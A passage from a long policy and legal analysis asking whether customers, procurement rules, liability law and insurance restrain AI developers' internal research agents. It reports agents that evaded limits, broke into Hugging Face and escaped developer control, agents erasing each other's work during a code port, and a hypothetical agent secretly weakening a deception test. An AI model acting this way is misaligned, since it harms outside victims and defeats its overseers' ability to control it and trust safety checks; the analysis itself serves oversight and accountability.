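His proposal addresses the weakness in most of the arguments for internal restraint, which is that outsiders have little besides a developer's word that it protects its weights, reads its logs and listens to its staff. Independent verification would help them check, but companies can refuse it. For its risk report, METR let participants withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, and let them remove such information from the report. METR kept the right to publish without their approval, which it considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

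TheZvi raises a different objection, that monitoring is not a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get around their limits, because later models will get better at it. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence, and he praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing such a frank account. But he thinks OpenAI mostly improved its ability to catch the attempts and left the underlying tendency in place. If so, better measurement might only show more precisely that a company is using a model it shouldn't be using. Transparency would then have to lead to somebody stopping the company, and Ball's July statement leaves open who that would be.

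### Open-weight, criminal and military use

The comparative objection is that the checks inside the laboratory may be weak, but internal research is still not the least constrained setting. This objection is also a reconstruction. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it at home, with no seller filtering the answers and no employer keeping logs. A criminal has the same freedom and is also trying to hide. A military can keep its use of agents secret and may be hard to sue.

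Ordinary law provides some constraint. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's briefing on AI agents that act against their employers, notes that wrongdoers can face fines, prison and orders to pay compensation, and that companies take on potential liability when they deploy agents. The table compares five settings. Entries marked as inferences are based on how the setting works, not on published studies. "Operator" means whoever runs the agent.

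| Setting | Customers | Procurement | Liability | Statute | Operator's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | Present. Kwon and Casper: public scrutiny often leads to fixes | Present. Albergotti: sellers advertise safety to business buyers | Present. DLA Piper: deployers face potential liability | Present. Kwon and Casper: rules focus on external release | Moderate. Albergotti: businesses fear embarrassing errors |
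| Internal research | Late at best. Kwon and Casper: no outside users to report problems | None. Kwon and Casper: access stays within the developer | Possible. DLA Piper: the same warning to deployers applies | Weak. Transformer: state laws require disclosure but set no minimum standard | High. Anthropic: theft of weights, discarded training |
| Open-weight model run by anyone | None. Inference: the user answers to no buyer | None. Inference: a download needs no negotiated contract | Possible. Inference: victims must first find the user | Weak. Transformer: the state AI safety laws address developers | Small. Inference: mostly the user's own files and money |
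| Criminal use | None. Inference: the victims aren't buyers | None. Inference: no contract protects the victims | On paper. DLA Piper: courts can order compensation | Strong on paper. DLA Piper: fines and prison | Small unless caught. Inference: the losses fall on victims |
| Military use | Present. The Cognitive Revolution: the Department of War is winding down its use of Anthropic | Present. The Cognitive Revolution: the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Weak. Inference: states can often claim immunity | Hard to judge. Inference: secrecy hides compliance | High. Inference: errors can expose secrets or endanger troops |

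If "least constrained" means having the fewest working checks, internal research probably isn't the least constrained setting. Someone with little to lose who runs a downloaded model in private faces fewer checks. A criminal faces severe penalties, but only after being identified and caught, whereas Anthropic is publicly known and easy to locate.

The number of checks is a poor measure of danger, though. Downloaded models are usually less capable, and the people running them usually have far less computing power and no access to a frontier developer's training code. In The Cognitive Revolution, Ball expects open models to go through a period of "distinct lag" behind the best closed ones. Weak checks on a much stronger system can therefore matter more than having fewer checks on a weaker one. The claim about internal research is easier to defend if limited to settings where the most capable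 models run with large resources.

Military use is a harder comparison, because armed forces can have both the resources and the secrecy. But when they buy a model from a developer, each organisation can refuse the other. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, respected Anthropic's limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that kill autonomously. When Anthropic uses an agent in its own laboratory, there is no second organisation that can refuse. A military that built its own model or downloaded one would also lack this check, and could well be freer than any laboratory.

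Poor security in internal research could also make criminal use far more dangerous. Criminals with open-weight models are limited partly by what those models can do, and stealing a helpful-only model from a laboratory would remove that limit.

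## Whether customers and procurement rules keep outside agents bounded

The case against internal research assumes that outside buyers penalise unpredictable agents, which would push sellers towards bounded ones. The best evidence comes from developers of agents for everyday use and from government purchasing terms.

### Agents in everyday use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in full use or in a pilot. The most common fields were finance, technology and corporate services, and a few of the agents served more than a million people a day.

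Of these agents, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Among the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the stages of the work in advance. One of their agents, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each stage but can't choose a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed-off environment with automatic checks on the code.

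The builders set these limits mainly because long runs go wrong. They mentioned hard problems, agents that plan differently each time, and users who don't want to wait. When asked about their biggest challenge, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Teams also told interviewers that they currently put quality ahead of security. The step limits are therefore much stronger evidence that people want correct results from their agents than that anyone wants to protect outsiders.

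The study suggests that ordinary companies, too, give agents more freedom in internal use than with customers. About 52% of the agents mainly served employees of the organisation that ran them, and 40% served external customers. Teams reported starting with employees because mistakes were less serious there and someone was available to catch them. Agents that dealt with customers had tighter limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical points.

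But they don't remove the limits. Even if every agent that went beyond 10 steps served employees, agents that stopped within 10 steps would still make up roughly 20 of those 52 percentage points. Their builders limited them without any outside customer asking, because the work had to be right. A frontier developer has the same reason to limit its research agents.

The survey is limited because it covered builders, not buyers, and recruited many of them through the researchers' own contacts and events. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed. The step counts are probably out of date, though the builders' reasons for them may be less dated.

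### How a contract limits an agent

A buyer can limit how many steps an agent takes between human checks without specifying a number. Suppose a contract requires the seller to get at least 80% of cases right before anybody corrects them. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one wrong step spoils the case, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is 0.98^*n*. This is 80.1% for 11 steps and 78.5% for 12, so a person has to check the work after 11 steps at most. If a better model gets 99.5% of steps right, the same contract allows 44 steps, so the limit rises as models improve, with no need to renegotiate.

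Agent builders tune their instructions and tests to one model, and a newer model can break them even if it is more capable. One team in Pan and colleagues' study had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Customers who insist on a stable version stop the seller from changing the agent at will. Kwon and Casper observed that laboratory staff have less need to insist on this.

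Approval steps limit the agent most directly. At one interviewed company, engineers carried out the agent's recommendations themselves. Another team gave its agent read-only access, so it could report a fault but couldn't change the live system. Audit logs let the buyer find out what an agent did, though they don't prevent it from acting. A seller who expects the buyer to read the logs has more reason to be careful.

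An indemnity is a seller's promise to cover certain losses or legal claims that the buyer faces. This gives the seller reason to block the riskiest actions or rule out some uses. But the buyer then has less reason to worry about those actions, so indemnities could increase or decrease overall caution.

Most of these terms protect the buyer, and other people benefit only when their interests match the buyer's. The team behind the insurance agent had a contract that barred its model provider from training on users' data, including medical records. This term benefits patients, and the team probably wanted it because it is responsible for their privacy.

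### What public buyers demand

Most US federal civilian agencies buy AI under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its central requirement is that contract terms "must provide the contracting agency the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate" the system's performance, risks and effectiveness. Sellers must allow time and access for independent tests. When agencies run those tests, they must use data they define themselves, which the seller shouldn't be able to see.

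These terms help an agency notice that an agent is misbehaving, but they don't require the agency to keep the agent bounded. OMB only encourages agencies to require sellers to correct unacceptable behaviour, or to restore an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It doesn't limit an agent's steps or running time. The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and AI that agencies acquire for basic, applied or experimental research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application within the agency. A government laboratory that bought a research agent, the closest outside equivalent of the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, might therefore have none of these duties.

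Stricter rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is the principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to public services. For these systems, OMB requires minimum risk-management practices and a plan to discontinue any system that isn't performing properly. *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, includes human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms among the practices for health care. An agent under these rules has to leave room for a person to intervene. But whether the rules apply depends on what an agent decides, not on how long it runs, so an agent that writes ordinary software all night may well fall outside them.

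The federal government's newer procurement demands mostly concern the content of a model's answers. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include principles on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in every new contract for a language model. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued buying guidance on the same two subjects in October 2026. A critic writing for the legal-affairs site Lawfare complains that sellers may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are not covered. Even if perfectly enforced, these principles would do little to limit an agent's running time or permissions.

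The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, at first wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI. Its March 2026 draft contract clause claimed a licence to use a seller's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The industry objected, and in June GSA narrowed the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also let sellers keep their source code, model weights and trade secrets to themselves. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that final language, with changes some industry groups had requested, was due to take effect on 19 October. Sellers were defending a restriction in this negotiation, as Anthropic was in its dispute with the Department of War.

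The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closer to supporting the premise that procurement rules keep outside agents bounded. A supplier that accepts them must build a system that people can oversee, override and "interrupt" through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, so a more autonomous agent needs more oversight. The system must record events automatically, and the supplier must test it before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance. If the supplier substantially modifies the system later, it must repeat the conformity assessment. An optional clause gives the buyer real-time access to the logs.

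Public bodies don't have to use these clauses, though, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. They may still spread, as *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls them an increasingly common reference for private contracts. But the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, describes the oversight duty in one version as "highly qualified". The duty in the 2025 text opens with the same words as in that version, and the clause specifying oversight measures is optional.

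Both the American and the European terms cover a little of the developer's own work. OMB wants contracts to set out how the seller tests its systems, and the Commission's clauses require quality control during development. A government could, in principle, go further and refuse to buy a model unless the developer had monitored the research agents that helped build it, though neither document specifically requires such monitoring. This condition would give customers a check on internal deployment, but only for models the developer wants to sell.

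### Customers who want longer runs

Buyers also have good reasons to want an agent that works for hours alone. Productivity was a motive for 80% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, and an agent that stops every few steps saves its user less time. Builders could accept a wait of minutes or longer for 66% of the agents, and 17% had no set limit on response time. Some teams already processed requests in overnight batches. Builders were held back mostly by the agents' unreliability, which better models reduce.

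In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted Rust because it prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. The agents translated the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

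Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. He banned those commands and divided the job among four groups of 16 agents. Two other agents reviewed each piece of code and were told to look for reasons it wouldn't work. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

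The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation stage took about two days and that Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compilation errors. According to Sumner's log, agents submitted code in the early hours of several mornings, so they presumably worked some of the time with nobody watching.

This run was long and used many agents, but the task was bounded. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, and the main job was to make the new version pass all of them. A customer who pays for 11 days of work like this isn't asking for an open-ended agent. Demand for long runs is therefore weaker evidence against the premise when the customer can say in advance what counts as finished.

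Sumner wasn't an outside customer, either. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. The port is therefore an example of internal deployment. It is relevant to the outside market mainly because Anthropic later put Sumner's account of it on the programme of a developer event, which also featured speakers from the large Japanese companies NTT, Mizuho and Mercari. The talk is weak evidence of what customers buy, but it suggests that Anthropic didn't expect the port to put them off.

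Customers received the result. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and that "barely anyone noticed". The software developer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than any on its public release page. Users could complain if the program crashed, but they had no say in how many agents wrote the Rust version, what those agents could access, or who was awake while they worked.

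### Laboratory engineers as customers

In some respects Sumner behaved like a demanding customer. He tried the agents on a small sample first, restricted them as soon as they damaged the work, and was prepared to reject the result. On 5 May, after outsiders found the unfinished code, he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment reprinted in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*. He merged it nine days later, once it worked. Other laboratory engineers can also refuse a tool that wastes their time, and they have to work with any bad code it produces. Their need for reliable tools probably explains some of the limits that Pan and colleagues found on agents serving employees.

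An engineer doesn't pay for the agent, however. The laboratory gives up the computing power it uses, which others could have used for experiments. A customer can also sue a seller that breaks a contract, or move to a competitor, while an engineer has no contract with the team that trained the agent. And if managers reward fast results, engineers may accept risks that a more patient buyer would refuse. This difference is one of degree, because outside customers can be impatient too.

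A more important difference is that someone who wants to use an agent in a large company or a government department often needs approval from separate security, legal and purchasing staff. Sumner, by contrast, wrote the agents' instructions, supervised them and decided to merge their work. A laboratory can divide these roles by giving a security team the power to veto a run. Its executives can withdraw that power when a deadline approaches, but they need a customer's agreement to change that customer's contract.

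Some outside agents are therefore still more tightly bounded than agents inside the laboratories, depending on the customer. The difference is greatest where a public agency uses an agent for high-impact decisions, or where a bank has negotiated approval steps and access to logs. It nearly disappears for a programmer who buys a subscription, accepts the standard terms and leaves an agent running overnight, because that person has no more outside supervision than an engineer in a laboratory and probably less. The difference is also small for people who aren't party to the contract. Buyers and laboratory engineers both want agents that do their work properly, but neither group has much reason to protect strangers unless somebody can hold them responsible for the harm.

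## Whether liability and insurance reach harm done by internal agents

An internal agent's victims usually have no contract with its developer and have bought nothing from it. Some legal claims require such a connection, so the developer's potential liability depends on which claims fit the harm. California law has mattered most so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and the first lawsuits over the 2026 incidents are in courts there.

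### Claims that need a customer

If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue the seller for breaking the contract. A stranger who loses files the same way generally can't, because the developer never promised the stranger anything. But the stranger can if the developer had accepted the stranger's terms, for example to use a website, and its agent then broke them.

Contracts also limit what sellers have to pay. Anthropic warns in its October 2026 share prospectus that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" when autonomous agents cause harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. A third party with a good claim could recover more than a customer would for the same damage, because third parties never agreed to those caps.

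Product liability lets people recover damages from the maker of a defective product, often without proving that the maker was careless. In most American states, the defendant must be in the business of selling or distributing products and must have sold or distributed the one that caused the harm. Giving a product away can count as distribution, but running an agent on the company's own servers normally doesn't.

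Most American litigation over harm from AI concerns products that the public can use. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the product liability theories in a suit by the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose suicide they blame on ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Even for these products, courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are a product, a service or a form of speech. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses that question using a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of that case to proceed in 2025.

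The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It may allow claims about internal agents, because "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of a product that nobody has sold. A developer that ran a new research agent in a European office might fall under that definition, though courts have not yet decided this.

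The directive's other limits would still exclude many likely claims. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, property damage or lost data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, and neither does data used professionally. A company couldn't claim the cost of rebuilding its servers under the directive after an agent broke in.

### Claims that don't need a customer

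A negligence claim does not require the defendant to have sold anything. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. In American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes other people reasonable care. A laboratory that tests an agent with internet access is in much the same position as a company that tests a truck on a public road.

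Many victims of hacking suffer purely financial losses, for which American courts often refuse compensation in negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak drove away their customers but left their property intact. If an agent disabled hospital equipment and injured patients, those patients could sue in negligence. An online shop that lost a week's sales might lose its case, unless it could persuade a court that the agent had damaged its property as well as its income.

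A stricter rule applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Whoever carries on such an activity is liable for the kind of physical harm that makes it dangerous, even if they took every reasonable precaution, and whether or not they sold anything. Under the usual American test, the activity must create a highly significant risk that remains despite reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

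A claimant could argue that training powerful agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer strictly liable. The developer could answer that better isolation would have prevented the incident, so the activity is safe with enough care. That answer would weaken the strict-liability claim but strengthen a negligence claim, because the developer would be admitting that a precaution was available. Courts don't seem to have applied the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to an AI developer yet, and its focus on physical harm makes it a poor fit for most hacking.

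Computer-misuse laws fit hacking much better, but they require a guilty state of mind. The main federal statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue under it if they suffer certain kinds of harm, most often losses of at least $5,000 in a year. California's statute covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. The intent is clear when an engineer orders an agent to break into a company, but if the engineer orders it to solve a test and it breaks into a company to get the answers, the claimant has to establish the required intent or knowledge from something other than the order.

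Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains how claimants hope to use the law to attribute the agents' actions to the company. Claimants still have to prove that the company knew, and the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Judges will have to decide how far a company's denial of knowledge amounts to the barred defence.

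### Hugging Face and the first lawsuits

Many of the usual problems of proof do not arise in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The victim is known, and OpenAI has said that its models were responsible. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has asked whether an innocent user should answer for an agent's unforeseen actions, but in this case OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so there was no separate user to share the blame.

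Hugging Face still hasn't sued OpenAI. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. Instead, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation. Hugging Face may also prefer to stay on good terms with one of the largest firms in its industry. If a victim with one of the clearest possible cases doesn't go to court, a developer can't assume that every harm will lead to a claim.

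On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without authorisation. It doesn't seek damages. Its claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break another law, in this case the computer-misuse statute.

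Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one could succeed, but LASST still has to show that the hack caused its spending. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST won everything it asked for, OpenAI would pay no compensation, though it could later face penalties if it violated a court order.

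California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. It alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which roughly means unreasonable interference with a community's rights or safety. Neither claim requires that anyone bought the agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. It also says OpenAI missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. Bonta calls the result "entirely foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

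If true, these allegations would also help a victim prove breach of duty in a negligence case. OpenAI replies, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That would only partly answer a negligence claim, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. In a 1932 case, an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios although most of their competitors didn't carry them either.

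The financial threat to OpenAI depends on how a court counts violations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation and says OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. If each of 80 occasions counted once against the two named defendants, the penalties would be $400,000. If the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading safety promise, the penalties could be much higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order to change its testing could cost more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

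The FTC's investigation is at an earlier stage. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* reports that the agency intends to demand documents and compel testimony from executives at the developers, and that it also wants information from METR. The FTC can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, which suits a case about false safety promises or leaked user data better than one about a break-in at another company. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

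The authorities can act even when a victim doesn't, and they can compel a company to hand over internal records. The Hugging Face case therefore shows that liability can reach internal agents to some extent, mainly through public enforcement. But the attack was public knowledge, and that is the condition most likely to be missing in other cases.

### Corrupted safety research

Suppose a developer asks an internal agent to build a test for whether models deliberately give false answers, and the agent secretly weakens the test. The next two models pass, and the developer sells the second. A hospital uses it and receives false advice about a dose, and a patient is injured.

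The sale helps the patient because American product liability can protect people other than the buyer. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but wouldn't have to know that sabotage inside the laboratory had caused the defect. The patient might still lose if the court treats the model's advice as a service rather than a product, or finds that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

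If the developer keeps the second model for internal use, or the product claim fails for another reason, the patient or another victim has to prove that the developer was negligent. That requires showing what a careful developer would have done, such as having a second team check the test, and there is little agreed practice to use as a standard. The developer also owns the relevant logs and may have deleted some of them by the time anyone is hurt.

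Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models that build other models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This might help a claimant show foreseeability, because a developer that had given investors this warning would struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Causation is harder to prove. In a negligence case, the claimant normally has to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose a second team would have had a 60% chance of noticing the weakened test, and the repaired test would then have had a 70% chance of keeping the dangerous model out of use. Using a second team would have had a 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, chance of preventing the injury. That is below 50%, so the claimant recovers nothing, even though the developer's carelessness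 considerably raised the risk. If the second team's chance had been 80%, the combined chance would be 56% and the claimant could recover in full. Nobody is likely to know either probability with that precision two models later.

There may also be no identifiable victim. The weakened test might make several models slightly more dangerous, or other laboratories might copy it. Either would somewhat raise everyone's risk of an accident, but American courts generally compensate people for harm, not for exposure to a small risk. The developer would have nobody to compensate until someone was injured and connected the injury to the test.

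### Why expected damages may not deter

A developer weighing the cost of a lawsuit will discount it for each way the claim might fail. In the earlier example of an agent left running overnight, the developer with $1 million of its own at stake refused the run only if it expected to pay more than about 23% of the third-party damage. Suppose victims identify the developer 80% of the time, half of those victims sue, and half of those who sue win full compensation. The developer then expects to pay 20% of the damage, so it allows the run. For the corrupted research, the expected share would probably be much lower, because the victims might never identify the cause.

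Because there is little precedent, these estimates could be too high or too low. One developer may treat novel claims as a remote danger, while another's lawyers may advise it to avoid anything that could lead to the first big judgment. A precedent against developers would strengthen deterrence. If cases settled without a ruling, later developers would remain unsure of their liability, even if the victims received generous payments.

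Very large harms raise a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a defendant that can't pay full damages "judgment-proof". Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it could pay only from those funds, it could cover about 13% of the damage from a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would pay no more for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of damages would give it no extra reason to prevent the worse one.

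Besides using its cash, Anthropic could sell new shares to pay its victims. Investors expect to value it at more than $1 trillion, though the share price would probably collapse after a catastrophe of that size. The company has also committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left. But frontier developers can pay in full for harms in the millions, which makes ordinary liability more effective against them than against a small start-up.

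### Insurance and the prospectus

An insurer could pay some of what the developer can't, but Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause and may not be able to insure itself adequately. After a catastrophe, any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise needed, according to the prospectus as quoted by CBS News. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the filing also describes the market for AI cover as young and says that cover for some liabilities may not be available on reasonable terms, or at all.

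Companies have a reason to list many risks in a prospectus, because shareholders can sue if they are misled, and a warning makes such a suit harder to win. The passages on insurance are therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers consider possible than of how likely it is. Once the company is listed, the threat of shareholder suits might still influence its internal research, since directors who hid a serious incident could face claims from investors even if the incident's victims never sued. Those claims would compensate the investors but not the victims.

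In the filing, Anthropic says that as AI takes over more research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). An insurer that reads this would have good reason to ask, before offering a price, how the company supervises its research agents.

Insurers' behaviour supports some of the company's pessimism. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims instead. Self-insurance would help pay claims, but without an outside insurer that could inspect the laboratory or refuse to cover it.

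Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, covering claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that insure against directors' liability and professional mistakes. These exclusions are optional and vary between policies, so an excluded risk may still be insurable elsewhere. They also affect ordinary companies that use AI, not just the laboratories. A developer without insurance may even become more careful, because it has to pay every claim itself until its money runs out.

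### Proposed reforms

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, made the best-known case for reform in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that courts or legislatures treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for the resulting harm even if nobody proves they were careless. This would cover internal agents, because liability would depend on the developer's activity, whether or not it had sold the model.

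Moving from negligence to strict liability would also affect how much risky research a developer does. Under negligence, a laboratory that takes reasonable precautions on each run pays nothing for the remaining risk, however many agents it runs. Strict liability makes it bear that risk on every run. The main objection is that a developer captures only part of the benefit of its research, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may abandon work that would have helped people overall. That objection is weaker when the main benefit of a run is a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

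Strict liability does not address a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller accident happens. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

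For example, suppose a kind of experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a small accident that ends up in court. The risk of catastrophe adds $10 million of expected harm to each experiment. Since only one experiment in a thousand reaches court, the court would have to add $10 billion to the damages in each case to make the developer bear the whole risk.

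The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because a jury has no good way to tell it from one in 100 million, which would cut the right addition from $10 billion to $100 million. The award might also violate the American constitution. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable, and $10 billion is a thousand times the $10 million loss. The Court has let judges consider the harm that could have resulted, which gives Weil's side an argument, though probably not a strong one. His method also works only if somebody notices a small accident and sues over it, and although people noticed the Hugging Face accident, its main victim didn't sue.

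Weil and others would also require developers to buy insurance. Cristian Trout, in a 2024 paper on the lessons of nuclear power, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI incidents, with developers strictly liable up to a limit. American nuclear operators already buy private insurance for each site and must contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover. For internal research, such a rule would let an outside insurer inspect a laboratory and refuse cover if its agents were poorly supervised.

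The chief objection is that insurers may not be able to price or bear the risk. An insurer that has promised at most $300 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. If the law required $100 billion of cover and nobody sold it, the rule would ban the research in effect. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators should decide on one openly rather than leave it to whether insurers will sell the cover. A shared fund among developers would provide more money and give each developer a reason to care about safety at the others' laboratories, but it would also make careful developers pay part of the costs of careless ones.

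None of these changes would help much with the corrupted safety test, because the injured patient still couldn't trace the harm. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. A similar presumption for internal research would make developers keep better records, since a developer without logs would find the presumption hard to rebut. It would also make some developers pay for injuries their agents didn't cause, and this would happen more often as the number of models between the agent and the injury grows.

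## Whether developers' own interest restrains their research agents

When victims can't sue, or choose not to, a developer's caution has to come largely from its own interest in avoiding trouble. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents and both slowed some of their own work, which allows a rough test of how far that interest restrains them. A developer that stops an agent at the first bad signs is more restrained than one that waits until somebody outside gets hurt. If it stops only because of bad publicity, that restraint won't apply when nobody outside finds out.

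Most of the known incidents happened outside ordinary research, either in training, where a model earns rewards for completing practice tasks, or in evaluations, where staff measure what a model can do, often with some safeguards removed. Only misbehaviour in ordinary use is direct evidence about research agents, but the other incidents show how well a company guards the computers its research agents also work on.

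### The incidents

The table covers the main cases. The long-horizon model is an unreleased OpenAI system trained to work alone for long periods. The dates for OpenAI's cases come from the company's own accounts and from Transformer, and the dates for Anthropic's cases come from Congressman Casar's letter and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Incident | What the agent was doing | Who was harmed | When the developer learned of it | When it told others | First response |
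|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model posts a result on GitHub | Evaluation, using a public contest | Only OpenAI, which lost a private result | Soon after the post | 20 July, at least 10 weeks later | Paused access to the model |
| The same model gets around other limits | Ordinary internal use | No reported outside victim | While monitoring its use | 20 July | The same pause |
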